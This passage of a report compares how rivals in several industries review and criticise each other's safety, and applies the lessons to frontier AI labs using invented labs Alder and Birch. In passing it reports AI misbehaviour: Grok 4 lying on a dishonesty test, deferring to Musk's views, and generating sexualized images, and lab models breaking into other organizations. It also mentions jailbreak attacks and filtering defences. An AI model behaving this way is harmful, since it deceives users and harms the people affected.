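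WANO has kept working through political conflict, though several utilities moved from its Moscow center to its Paris center after Russia invaded Ukraine. INPO and WANO's Atlanta center work with some plants in China, according to Gallier, so political rivalry does not always stop operators from letting foreign experts in.

### Airlines share data and don't advertise safety

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had nearly done the same thing. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

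Two years later the US government created the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send in confidential reports of mistakes and close calls. The space agency NASA runs the system, so the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish pilots, does not learn who wrote the reports. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. The FAA usually doesn't penalize a pilot who broke a rule unintentionally and reported it within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

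Many airlines also pool data from flight recorders through a program run jointly by the FAA and the industry. MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, has combined the data since 2007. An airline can see whether its pilots approach a particular runway too fast more often than average, but it can't look up a named competitor's figures. Airlines' safety staff also describe incidents to one another in more detail at regular closed meetings.

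US airlines and regulators set out in the late 1990s to cut the risk of dying on a commercial flight by 80 percent within ten years, and they slightly exceeded that target. Shared data helped them choose what to fix, though better aircraft and cockpit warning systems account for some of the improvement.

Airlines rarely say in advertisements that they are safer than a competitor. In the 1988 film *Rain Man*, a character refuses to fly with any airline but Qantas because, he says, it has never crashed. Many other airlines cut the scene from the version they showed in flight.

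One likely reason is that passengers who think about crashes may decide not to fly at all. The economists Jean-Claude Bosch, Woodrow Eckard and Vijay Singal tested this with airlines' share prices after crashes, and reported in 1998 that some passengers switched to other airlines and some flew less. Share prices did better at airlines that served many of the same routes as the airline that had the crash than at those that served few. So a direct competitor could gain from a crash without saying anything, while the industry lost customers. This is only indirect evidence about advertising, because a real crash frightens people more than a rival's slogan does.

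Another reason is that fatal accidents are too rare to rank large airlines reliably. If a carrier boasts about its safety record, a single crash could undermine the claim.

Aircraft makers have been less restrained. Around 2000 Airbus promoted its four-engined A340 with the slogan "4 engines 4 long haul". Boeing objected to the suggestion that its competing 777, which has two engines, was less safe over oceans. The slogan was awkward for Airbus too, because it also sold a twin-engined jet, the A330. Regulators let twin-engined aircraft fly far from an airport only if their engines have proved very reliable, and most airlines came to prefer these aircraft because they burn less fuel. Airbus stopped selling the A340 in 2011, and its successor has two engines.

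AI labs resemble aircraft makers more than airlines because they design the product, and aviation's private review is weaker among manufacturers. The data airlines pool mostly covers how they fly and maintain aircraft. Airbus doesn't send engineers to check how Boeing tests its flight software. The airlines' shared data didn't prevent the first Boeing 737 MAX crash in 2018, which faulty flight-control software helped cause. A second crash followed five months later, and the two killed 346 people.

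### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

The chemical industry had a similar reason to act after the gas leak at Bhopal in 1984. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. In 1989, the industry's main US trade association created a program called Responsible Care and required all members to join it and follow more than 100 management practices on subjects such as pollution, plant safety and relations with neighbors.

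But companies set their own targets and graded their own progress, in reports that their chief executives signed. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste without saying how much, and a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member but had not done so by 2000.

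King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether this was enough. They used government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 facilities that belonged to about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business.

Companies that joined tended to pollute more than comparable companies that didn't, and they did not improve faster afterward. In some of King and Lenox's models they improved more slowly, though that gap disappeared when the models allowed for lasting differences between companies. The industry as a whole cut toxicity-weighted emissions by almost half over the decade, but reductions sped up after 1990 only among companies outside the program.

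King and Lenox's explanation is that a careless company could join, do little and look as responsible as everyone else. This is a serious objection to self-regulation without checks, because the public might have judged each company more accurately if the program had not existed.

This comparison could mislead because companies chose whether to join the association, and those that joined may have found pollution harder to reduce for other reasons. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger addressed this problem by looking at a company's other plants. For example, local pressure in New Jersey might make a company more likely to join Responsible Care, but it should not directly affect pollution at the company's plant in Louisiana. This allowed them to estimate the effect of membership itself on pollution at the Louisiana plant. They also found that membership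 did not reduce pollution on average, and some of their estimates suggested that it increased pollution.

Responsible Care may have done more to prevent accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) applied a similar method to 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li and Khanna) lists it among the studies in which members' performance improved. Accidents put an industry in the news, so members might have tried harder to prevent them than to reduce routine pollution.

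The program improved the industry's reputation, regardless of its effect on pollution. Barnett and King found that after Responsible Care began, an accident at one chemical company no longer did much harm to the share prices of others. The benefit appeared when the company that had the accident was a member, and companies outside the program benefited as much as members. Barnett and King think members reassured people by opening plants to visitors and explaining the risks in advance. That could be good if people had been too afraid of chemical plants, but it also means that an industry can repair its reputation without reducing its pollution any faster.

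From 2005 the association required outside auditors to certify members. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Serious accidents are uncommon, so the study might have missed a modest improvement, but certification clearly did not make Responsible Care as effective as INPO.

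King and Lenox suspected that self-regulation needs "informed outsiders" who can both see what companies do and punish them for it. The later results support the need for punishment more than the need for information. Auditors gave the program more information, but a company with a poor audit still faced nothing like the NRC or pressure from a group of angry chief executives.

### What AI labs have and what they lack

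Private review seems to have worked in nuclear power because reviewers saw the plants' internal work, companies faced consequences for ignoring them, a regulator could step in, and a bad accident at one plant would hurt every company.

| Condition | Nuclear power (US) | Airlines (US) | Chemicals (US) | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Two weeks inside each plant | Confidential reports and pooled flight data | Self-assessment, with outside audits from 2005 | Some tests of released models |
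| Price of ignoring reviewers | Pressure from other executives, higher premiums, possible suspension | Action by the regulator | Possible expulsion | None that is publicly known |
| Regulator | Can close a plant | Can ground an airline | Enforces pollution and safety laws, but does not run the program | State law on disclosure, with no licensing |
| Shared costs | Accident fund, joint insurer and reputation | Mainly reputation | Mainly reputation | Mainly reputation |

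AI labs already meet the last condition, but only in its weakest form. An accident at one lab could damage trust in the others, but no law makes Anthropic pay for harm done by an OpenAI model. The chemical industry had roughly the same incentive, and the program it created did more to improve the industry's image than to reduce its emissions.

AI developers give each other partial access at best. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models in 2025, neither inspected how the other monitors its internal models or decides on a release. Reviewers with the access that INPO's teams have at nuclear plants might have learned that OpenAI's staff saw a warning in June 2026 and did not stop the test that led to the Hugging Face breach. The Frontier Model Forum has not announced any power to inspect or penalize its members.

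The largest gap is probably the lack of a regulator like the NRC. California can take a lab to court for breaking its own published safety framework, but the state does not license frontier models, and its law does not require regular inspections like the NRC's. If reviewers from several labs told the invented lab Alder that its safeguards were inadequate, and Alder released its model anyway, the reviewers could not turn to a regulator with the power the NRC had over Peach Bottom. They could publish their findings, but Alder would probably not let them in again.

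There are few frontier labs, so they should be able to put pressure on each other more easily than the chemical industry's hundreds of companies could. But labs compete much harder than utilities did in the 1980s, when most sold electricity in their own territory at prices that regulators approved. Utilities continued to share safety information after they began competing in some markets, so competition doesn't rule out sharing. However, they had already been sharing for years by then, and few of them had trade secrets as valuable as a lab's training methods.

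Labs also change their product much faster. The oil spill commission warned that oil companies could not simply copy INPO, because nuclear plants stay in one place and use a few familiar designs, while drilling technology keeps changing and companies want to protect it. A review every two years would miss several generations of AI models.

Even INPO finds it harder to work with companies that compete on technology. It has had little contact with some of the companies developing new reactors, and developers want to protect their intellectual property. Gallier reports that INPO is drawing up nondisclosure agreements with some of them so they can begin talking.

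## In which industries do rivals criticize each other's safety openly?

Software comes closest to having open safety criticism between rivals. Google's security researchers report flaws in products from Apple, Microsoft and Samsung, then publish the details after a deadline, whether or not the flaws have been fixed. British drug companies file formal complaints about each other's promotion, and the rulings are public. Oil executives criticized BP after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, when Congress questioned them side by side. Waymo has criticized other self-driving companies, mostly without naming them. Nuclear operators inspect each other but keep the results confidential. AI labs could copy the rules that make open criticism work in software and medicines, but much of their safety work is harder to check than a software bug or an advertisement.

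### Google's bug hunters

Google set up Project Zero in 2014 to look for unknown security flaws in widely used software, including its competitors'. The team works to fixed rules, which it sets out in Google Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*:

1. It sends the vendor (the company responsible for the software) a detailed technical report.
2. Soon afterward, it adds the vendor, the product and the date to a public list, without technical details.
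3. Ninety days after the report, it publishes the details, whether or not the vendor has fixed the flaw.

If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets only 7 days to fix it. Project Zero also publishes early if the vendor asks or if someone else has made the details public. It can delay publication to prevent very widespread harm, but has done so only five times in 12 years. The longest delay, 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the processors of most of the world's computers.

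These rules date from November 13, 2026. Under the previous version, a vendor that met the deadline got another 30 days for users to install the fix, and one that was nearly ready could get a 14-day extension. A flaw fixed on day 85 now becomes public on day 90 instead of day 115, but one fixed on day 10 stays secret longer than before, until day 90 rather than day 40. The deadline will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028.

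*Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) attributes the change to AI. Language models help attackers find the same flaws sooner and work out from a fix which flaw it repaired, so withholding the details protects users less than it did. The models have also helped Project Zero find several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and it no longer has time to argue with vendors about whether each one is fixed.

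Vendors told Project Zero that immediately cutting its deadline to 30 days could expose users to attacks while companies were still learning to work faster. They also worried that they would neglect worse flaws reported by people who set no deadline, and that some companies would stop trying to meet a deadline they thought impossible. Project Zero responded by phasing in the change.

### How often vendors meet the deadline

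By July 2025 Project Zero had set a 90-day deadline for 2,131 flaws and had published only 95 of them before users could get a fix, according to Google Project Zero (2019), a page the team updates. Since February 2015, vendors had fixed about 85 percent of flaws within 90 days, or 96.9 percent counting the 238 they fixed during a 14-day extension that no longer exists.

A 30-day deadline will be much harder to meet. Google Project Zero's public list, *Reporting Transparency*, showed 57 reports from 2026 that vendors had dealt with by November 3, only 19 of them within 30 days.

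Project Zero's deadlines probably made vendors fix flaws faster. For more than a decade before Project Zero, Google's researchers let vendors decide when to disclose flaws. Many fixes took over six months and some never came. After the deadlines began, one vendor responded 40 percent faster and another released security updates twice as often. These are Google's own figures. Google also acknowledges that some vendors put Project Zero's reports first, so some of the improvement may have meant slower fixes for flaws that other people reported.

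A bug report is not necessarily criticism of a company's safety practices. Willis (2025), announcing Project Zero's public list, wrote that the mere existence of flaws should be "neither surprising nor alarming". Publicly noting that a company still hasn't fixed a flaw after three months is much closer to criticism, and Project Zero does this without having to call anyone careless.

### Microsoft's objection

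Google angered Microsoft on January 11, 2015, by publishing a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft planned to release the fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Chris Betz, who ran Microsoft's security response team, said the decision felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'", as eWeek's *Microsoft Blasts Google's Handling of Windows 8.1 Flaw Disclosure* (2015) reported. He said that attackers almost never exploited privately reported flaws before a fix came out, but exploited flaws published early far more often. He added that Microsoft's researchers also found flaws in competitors' products, but that Microsoft did not think it right to publish them before a fix existed.

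Google responded the next month by introducing the 14-day extension, which would have covered the Windows flaw (Google, 2015). It still defended deadlines in general, pointing out that vendors had fixed 95 percent of recent flaws in time and that attackers often already know about flaws in important products. It also promised to hold its own products, Chrome and Android, to the same deadline.

Google has kept the last promise publicly, to its own embarrassment. Of the six overdue flaws on the November 2026 list, five were in Android or in Google's Pixel devices. The same list had 44 reports that had not yet reached their deadline, 33 of them about Apple's software. The presence of Google's own failures on the list would weaken any complaint Apple might make that Google is singling out its main rival in phones.

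Betz's concern about users has become more serious. Project Zero has long argued that publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers little, because they need skill and usually several other flaws to turn it into a working attack. AI models now supply some of that skill. Silvanovich answers that the same models make attackers more likely to find the flaw on their own, so users are at risk whether or not it is published.

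### Oil companies after Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and left a BP well pouring oil into the Gulf of Mexico. On June 15, with the well still leaking, the heads of ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips, Shell Oil and BP America testified together before a House subcommittee.

BP's competitors were unusually blunt about the Gulf disaster. Exxon's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, said his company would not have drilled the well the way BP did. Petroleum News reported that the other executives distanced themselves from BP and suggested that some of its design decisions might have endangered the well. Chevron's John Watson called the disaster "preventable" in his prepared testimony, according to IndustryWeek's *BP Rivals Slam Firm Over Gulf Disaster*.

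The executives had a strong motive to say so. *Gulf oil spill* (Los Angeles Times, 2010) reported that Congress was considering new limits on offshore drilling, new regulations and higher taxes, and that the executives wanted to head these off. If BP had ignored normal practice, Congress had less reason to restrict the other companies.

The legislators had read the other companies' spill response plans and, according to Newsday, called them "virtually identical" to BP's. Representative Henry Waxman criticized the industry's "cookie cutter" approach. Several of the plans, like BP's, discussed how to protect walruses, which do not live in the Gulf of Mexico. Tillerson told the hearing that Exxon had a better response plan, but Courthouse News also quotes him admitting that "we are not well equipped to deal with this".

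The executives' testimony still hurt BP. When its global chief executive, Tony Hayward, testified before Congress later that week, legislators repeatedly brought up his rivals' statements. Representative John Sullivan told him the accident might not have happened if an American company had been running the rig. Scientific American's *Congress Hammers BP CEO for Dodging Deepwater Spill Responsibility* adds that federal workplace inspectors had cited BP for 760 safety violations in five years, compared with eight at ConocoPhillips and one at Exxon. Most of those violations were at refineries, so they are weak evidence of who drilled deep wells more carefully.

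The executives did more to isolate BP than to inform the public. Two committee chairmen had already published a letter describing five risky decisions about the well, including BP's use of 6 devices to center the pipe when its contractor had recommended 21. It was useful to hear experts say that other companies would have chosen differently. But the legislators who had compared the companies' plans told the public more about whether the rest of the industry could handle a spill.

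Later events supported the legislators. In July the four competitors announced a joint $1 billion system for containing deep-water spills, which they would probably not have needed if their plans had been adequate. The following January, the presidential commission on the spill concluded that the failures extended beyond BP to other companies and the government.

### Drug companies and the complaints panel

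British drug companies can accuse each other of breaking the industry's code of practice, which covers how they promote prescription medicines. The PMCPA, the industry's self-regulatory body, hears the complaints. Most are about promotion, so they are further from safety work than Project Zero's reports. But a misleading claim about a medicine's risks or benefits can lead a doctor to prescribe the wrong medicine.

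Before complaining to the PMCPA about a rival, a company must try to settle the matter privately. PMCPA's *Intercompany dialogue* recommends a telephone call, followed by a letter that lists each alleged breach. The accused company normally has ten working days to respond, and a senior manager from each side must join the last round of talks. If the talks fail, the company can complain to the PMCPA, but only if its own chief executive signs or authorizes the complaint.

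A panel of PMCPA staff then decides the case on evidence from both sides. The complainant has to show that a breach is more likely than not. Either company can appeal to a board where independent members, including doctors, pharmacists and a patients' representative, must outnumber drug company executives. The PMCPA publishes a report on every completed case.

Companies don't complain about each other often, but the number is rising. According to PMCPA's *Annual Report 2025*:

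| Year of complaint | Cases that went ahead | Brought by another company |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 130 | 2 |
| 2024 | 119 | 5 |
| 2025 | 100 | 9 |

These figures leave out disputes that companies settled privately. Companies also seem to prepare their cases well. The PMCPA took up nine of the ten company complaints it received in 2025, compared with about half of all complaints about drug companies.

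A company that loses must promise in writing to stop the practice and must pay a charge for each matter it lost. PMCPA's *Administrative charges* lists the charge for members from 2015 to 2023 as £3,500, or £12,000 if the company appealed and lost. These sums are small for a large drug company, so publicity and audits matter more. PMCPA's *Sanctions* explains that the appeal board can order an audit, a public correction or a reprimand, and can require advance approval of a company's promotional material. The board can also refer the company to the industry's trade association, which can expel it. For complaints received in 2024, the board ordered two audits and two public reprimands and referred no companies to the association.

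Under Clause 2 of the code, bringing discredit on the industry is an especially serious breach, and the PMCPA advertises such cases in the medical press. Drug companies thus protect their shared reputation by exposing the offender, while AI labs may be keeping quiet to protect theirs.

### Pfizer against Sanofi

Pfizer and Sanofi both sell products that protect babies from RSV, a virus that infects the lungs. Britain chose Pfizer's vaccine, Abrysvo, for its national program. Paul Hudson, then Sanofi's chief executive, told a Sunday newspaper that the choice was about money. In February 2026, the PMCPA announced in *Case ruled in breach of Clause 2* (2026) that Sanofi had made misleading claims and disparaged Pfizer's vaccine.

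Pfizer complained about a Sanofi press release, two articles and two social media posts. In the press release, Sanofi compared RSV hospitalization rates among babies in Spain and Britain, and claimed a "public health advantage" for its own product, Beyfortus. PMCPA (2026) found the comparison misleading and one of Sanofi's claims impossible to substantiate. It publicly reprimanded Sanofi over the articles and posts. The appeal board also asked Sanofi to bring an outside audit report to the board's October 15 meeting, where it would consider further sanctions. Fierce Pharma's *Sanofi reprimanded for disparaging Pfizer’s RSV vaccine* attributes the scrutiny to the PMCPA's fear that Sanofi's claims could undermine trust in vaccination.

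Under these rules, Pfizer could accuse a rival formally, but Sanofi got into trouble for disparaging a rival's product in the press without good enough evidence. That is a reasonable arrangement if the panel is fair and fast. The panel seems fairly reliable, since 98 percent of its rulings on complaints from 2024 were either accepted by companies and other complainants or upheld on appeal. But it is slow. *2025 Annual Report* (Fell, 2026) gives an average of 52 weeks for complaints received in 2024. The average for 2025 is 34 weeks so far, though that excludes open cases, which may well be the slowest.

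The PMCPA also depends on others to notice problems. *Pharmaceutical Industry Off-label Promotion and Self-regulation* points out that the PMCPA does not investigate and decides only on what the two sides submit. If a company refuses to accept its authority, the complaint goes to the government's medicines regulator, the MHRA, which prefers companies to try private talks and the industry's own system first, according to the MHRA's *Delivering High Standards in Medicines Advertising Regulation 2020*.

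### Waymo and its competitors

Leaders of Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, have occasionally criticized competitors, with no set procedure for doing so. In March 2018, days after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, said he was confident that Waymo's technology could have handled such a situation. Uber had already suspended its tests. Federal investigators later found that Uber's software had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and they criticized the company's weak safety culture. Their findings reflected badly on Uber but did not show that Waymo's cars could have avoided the crash.

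In January 2021 Waymo announced that it would stop using the term "self-driving" because some carmakers used it inaccurately and gave people a false idea of what their systems could do. The announcement named no company, but Tesla was selling a system called Full Self-Driving that required the driver to watch the road. Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, did name Tesla in a German magazine that month. He said Tesla made a good driver-assistance system, but that it was a mistake to think such a system could gradually become one that needs no driver. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied that Tesla had better AI hardware and software than Waymo, but did not address the point about safety.

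Musk has also attacked Waymo's approach to safety. In August 2025 he argued that lidar and radar, sensors that Waymo uses and Tesla does not, make cars less safe because their readings can conflict with the cameras'. He said this was why Waymo's cars could not drive on highways. Waymo began taking paying passengers on freeways that November.

In October 2025, an interviewer asked Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, which other companies were making roads safer. She said she didn't know, because they weren't telling the public what was happening with their fleets. She argued that a company that takes the driver out of the car should be open about the results. Altman gave a similar answer about Anthropic a year later, but he didn't call for openness.

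Outsiders could check Mawakana's complaint. Waymo was publishing how far its cars had driven and how often they had crashed, with comparisons to human drivers. US regulators require companies to report crashes involving automated driving, but Tesla was asking the regulators to withhold its descriptions of the crashes from the public. Waymo chooses how to present its comparisons, however, and despite its openness, it recalled its software in December 2025 because some of its taxis had driven past stopped school buses.

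### The four industries compared

| | Evidence others can check | Fixed procedure | Critic exposed to the same criticism | Body that rules on disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Technical report that other engineers can test | Yes, with a deadline | Yes, Google lists its own late fixes | None |
| Oil, 2010 | Spill plans and BP's records | None beyond the hearing itself | Yes, but only because legislators compared the plans | None at the hearing; a commission reported later |
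| UK medicines | The promotional material and the data behind it | Yes, from private talks to appeal | Yes, the same code covers everyone | Panel and appeal board |
| Self-driving cars | Crash data, with gaps | None | Yes, through recalls and crash reports | Regulators investigate crashes, not rivals' claims |

Rivals criticize each other's safety most regularly in software and medicines, the two industries with a fixed procedure for doing so. Project Zero works without a judge because engineers can usually test whether a flaw exists. Competent people can disagree about whether a comparison between medicines is misleading, so the medicines system needs a judge.

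A procedure also makes a critic's motives matter less. Project Zero can't easily time a disclosure to spoil a competitor's product launch, because it sets the disclosure date when it reports the flaw. The oil executives and Waymo's leaders chose what to say about their competitors, and their statements usually served their own interests.

Alphabet owns Google, Waymo and Google DeepMind. Google's security researchers and Waymo both publicly criticize competitors, but no comparable criticism from Google DeepMind is known. A general rule at Alphabet against criticizing rivals therefore can't explain the difference. Waymo could point to more open crash data than its competitors published, whereas Google DeepMind's safety grades are close to those of its main rivals.

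### What AI labs could copy

AI labs could adopt most of Project Zero's procedure without anyone's permission. Suppose Alder, one of the invented labs, announces it will test every major new model, including its own, send each developer the results within 30 days of release, and publish them 60 days after that. Birch could still dispute the tests, but it would have trouble claiming that Alder had singled it out. A researcher who hesitates to criticize a competitor, as Boaz Barak did, might find it easier to publish results under a rule that covered his own employer.

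Under its latest change, Project Zero publishes a flaw on the same day whether or not the vendor has fixed it, so nobody has to agree on what "fixed" means. This would suit AI particularly well, because a developer can block one jailbreak prompt but can rarely show that no rewording of it will work.

Project Zero succeeds partly because software bugs are easy to demonstrate. An AI model's failures can be harder to reproduce, because the model may refuse a dangerous request nine times and answer it the tenth, and the developer can change the model before anyone repeats the test. Grading the answers is also difficult, as OpenAI found when it tested Claude in 2025. Publishing the details can be riskier too, because almost anyone may be able to use a working jailbreak, whereas a Project Zero report usually describes only one part of an attack. Alder might therefore have to publish only how often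 Birch's model gave dangerous answers and let a trusted outsider check the prompts.

A panel like the PMCPA's would be better for disputes that no test can settle, such as whether a system card is misleading. If Birch's safety framework promised a bioweapons test before release and its system card reported none, Alder could file a complaint and Birch would have to answer it. But the panel would need more precise rules than many safety frameworks now contain. It would also need backing from a regulator like the MHRA, because otherwise Birch could refuse to take part.

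Labs should be careful about copying the rule against disparagement. Such a rule might have discouraged Barak's and Samuel Marks's blunt posts about Grok 4, which reached the public within days, whereas a ruling would have taken months even at the PMCPA's improved pace.

Neither system would cover much of what happens inside a lab. No competitor could have tested from outside how OpenAI's staff would handle the warning that came before the Hugging Face breach, or presented the evidence to a panel.

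## What does outside accountability lose when rivals stay silent?

When rivals stay silent, regulators, courts, investors and journalists mainly lose expert judgment on whether a company's published tests were any good and whether a missing safeguard would have been practical. They lose less information about hidden practices, which rivals rarely know about either, and little when a lapse is obvious, because other people point it out. It is hard to say how much difference more criticism would make, because in the best-known case of a lab disclosing more after competitors' staff criticized it, the lab may have done so for several other reasons.

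### What rivals could tell the public

Suppose Birch, one of the invented labs, reports in a system card that its new model gave no useful help with growing a pathogen. A journalist can repeat that result, but a tester at Alder may notice that Birch asked each question only once and gave the model no tools. She knows from her own work how much more a model can do when testers try harder. Some outsiders know this too, but few have run such tests with a frontier lab's resources.

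Alder can also report a safeguard's drawbacks. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that a set of filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks against one of its models from 86 percent to 4.4 percent in automated tests. The filters raised computing costs by 23.7 percent and made the model refuse an additional 0.38 percent of ordinary requests. After one lab has published such figures, another can't easily tell a regulator that filters are impossible or ruinously expensive. But Anthropic did not say which competitors lacked such filters, so outsiders had to make that comparison themselves.

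Courts need evidence about other companies' safety practices to decide whether a company was negligent. In a well-known 1932 American case, two tugboats lost the barges they were towing in a storm that radio forecasts had predicted. The tugs had no working radios, and most tug companies didn't supply them. The appeals court held the owners liable anyway, because a reliable set cost little and at least one other company had equipped its tugs. A court judging an AI lab would want to know what safety measures other labs take and how much they cost, and the people who know best work at those labs.

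A competitor's criticism can also embarrass a company more than an academic's can, because the competitor faces the same costs and deadlines. For example, members of Congress embarrassed BP's chief executive by repeatedly quoting other oil companies to him.

When rivals stay silent, outsiders often have to wait for a company to report its own failures. The public learned of the warning that preceded the Hugging Face breach only when OpenAI described it in August 2026. Rivals presumably didn't know about the warning either, but they could have said earlier whether OpenAI's way of isolating such tests was normal. Anthropic would have been a poor judge of that, because its models had broken into other organizations.

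Employees sometimes come forward instead, at some personal risk. A former xAI engineer who now heads an AI safety think tank sued the company in 2026, claiming it had illegally fired him, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

### Why silence may cost little

Outsiders can often spot a lapse without a competitor's help. In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, said the company was shedding a "veneer of safety" it had used in its marketing. She also argued that Anthropic's policies had always concentrated on future catastrophes and neglected harm from current chatbots, such as ordinary errors. OpenAI was unlikely to make that second complaint, because its own framework also concentrates on severe risks. Labs share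 some blind spots, so more criticism between them would not reveal everything outsiders need to know.

Authorities also didn't need a competitor's opinion to act in January 2026, when Grok was producing sexualized images of real women and of children on X. Within a few days, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot and Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation.

Criticism between rivals also tends to become personal. The insults in Amodei's leaked memo, for example, drew more attention than his argument about OpenAI's safeguards. Such hostility could end cooperation between labs, although OpenAI and Anthropic were still working together on safety in September 2026, after months of public insults.

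Restraint can also encourage disclosure. If Anthropic had attacked OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, lawyers at every lab would have had a reason to disclose less about the next accident. This is a good reason to go easy on a company that volunteers bad news, but it doesn't apply to one that withholds a system card.

### How much to believe a competitor

A competitor gains from making its rival look bad, so a listener has to ask how likely it was to make the criticism even if the criticism were false. Bayes' rule, a standard formula for updating beliefs, gives the answer:

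*odds after the criticism* = *odds before* × (*chance of the criticism if it is true* ÷ *chance of the criticism if it is false*)

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30 percent chance (odds of 3 to 7) that Birch's safety tests are inadequate, and Birch's rival Alder then says they are. If Alder would say so 90 percent of the time when it was true and 80 percent of the time when it was false, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.125 (90/80), and the listener's estimate rises to about 33 percent. If Alder were equally likely to say it in both cases, the estimate would not change.

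The table compares this with three other kinds of critic. All the numbers are invented.

| Alder's habit | Chance it criticizes if Birch's tests are inadequate | Chance it criticizes if they are adequate | Listener's estimate after criticism | Listener's estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks rivals almost regardless | 90% | 80% | 33% | 18% |
| Rarely criticizes anyone | 20% | 2% | 81% | 26% |
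| Says its own tests have the same fault | 10% | 0.5% | 90% | 28% |
| Tests every rival under a published rule | 80% | 8% | 81% | 9% |

A lab that rarely criticizes anyone is much more believable when it does, because it probably wouldn't have bothered without a good reason. A lab that admits to the same fault in its own work is more believable still, because the admission hurts its business. But a listener learns very little from either lab's silence. A listener who thought there was a 30 percent chance that a test was bad would lower that estimate only to 26 or 28 percent, because these labs say nothing about most of the bad tests they see. Regulators therefore shouldn't treat the labs' current silence about each other's work as approval.

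The last row shows that a critic can speak often and still be believed. If 30 of 100 companies like Birch had inadequate tests, an Alder that rarely speaks would expose 6 of them and wrongly accuse 1 or 2 others. An Alder that tests every company under a fixed rule, as Google's security researchers do with software, would expose 24 and wrongly accuse 5 or 6. Its criticism would be equally credible, and the absence of criticism would be some evidence that a company's tests were adequate.

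Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 resembles the third row because he had just left Anthropic and criticized both it and OpenAI. His post was also less predictable, since Fortune (2026) noted that most such rebukes from departing staff had been about OpenAI and that Anthropic had largely avoided them.

Elon Musk used similar reasoning on a podcast that month, saying that when many people at Anthropic and OpenAI call their own models very dangerous, "I think we should believe them" (Legum 2026, *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*). Legum was more skeptical and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was reining in its development. A lab that calls its model dangerous is also telling customers that the model is powerful, so the admission may hurt the lab less than it seems to. The lab would get no such benefit from admitting that its tests were careless.

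### What xAI published after July 2025

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic criticized the missing system card within days. On August 20 xAI published both a model card for Grok 4 and a final version of its safety framework, which it calls a risk management framework. It then published cards for Grok 4 Fast in September and Grok 4.1 in November, so the August card was not a single concession.

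In the Grok 4 card, xAI reported results from tests of knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and described filters for dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. The results support Dan Hendrycks's statement in July that the company had run such tests, but the card was published in August and doesn't prove which tests came before the release. xAI also reported that Grok 4 lied 43 percent of the time on a test that pressures models to be dishonest, which was within the generous 50 percent limit in the company's framework.

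It is tempting to credit the critics with these disclosures, but xAI was under a lot of other pressure:

- It had published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised an updated version within three months. It missed that deadline in May, and a watchdog group, The Midas Project, drew attention to the delay.
- Grok's praise of Hitler in early July had already brought the company worldwide criticism.
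- The US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million on July 14, which gave officials and legislators a reason to ask about Grok's safety.
- xAI signed the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI on July 31, two days before new legal duties for developers took effect. Companies that sign must write a safety framework and a report on each of their most capable models.
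- California's legislature was considering the bill that became its law on frontier models.

xAI had therefore promised a framework before anyone at a rival lab complained about Grok 4, and that document may simply have been late. The card is harder to explain this way. The European code mainly requires companies to send their reports to regulators, so it doesn't fully explain why xAI published one. xAI had also agreed at the Seoul summit to be open about its risk assessments, but it had not joined the earlier White House commitments, under which several labs promised a public report with each major release, as Nolan pointed out.

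Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after it first released the model in March 2025, and no competitor is known to have complained officially. A late card can apparently appear without pressure from a rival lab, which is another reason for caution about what led to xAI's decision. An internal message or an account from someone who took part in that decision would be better evidence, but neither appears to be public.

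It is also hard to tell whether Samuel Marks's criticism led to a smaller change at xAI. Marks had complained that Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions before answering political questions. Within days, xAI said it had changed the model's instructions to stop this and posted the details on GitHub, a site for sharing code. But many users and reporters had noticed the behavior too, and the company might have fixed it without Marks.

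The criticism's effect on the press is easier to trace. Nolan quoted Marks in her Fortune article about the missing card, so readers heard from a specialist at a frontier lab that xAI had broken with other major labs' practice. The article would have been weaker if every such researcher had kept quiet. It is unknown whether the article influenced anyone at xAI, and publishing cards did not prevent the image scandal the following January.

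### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

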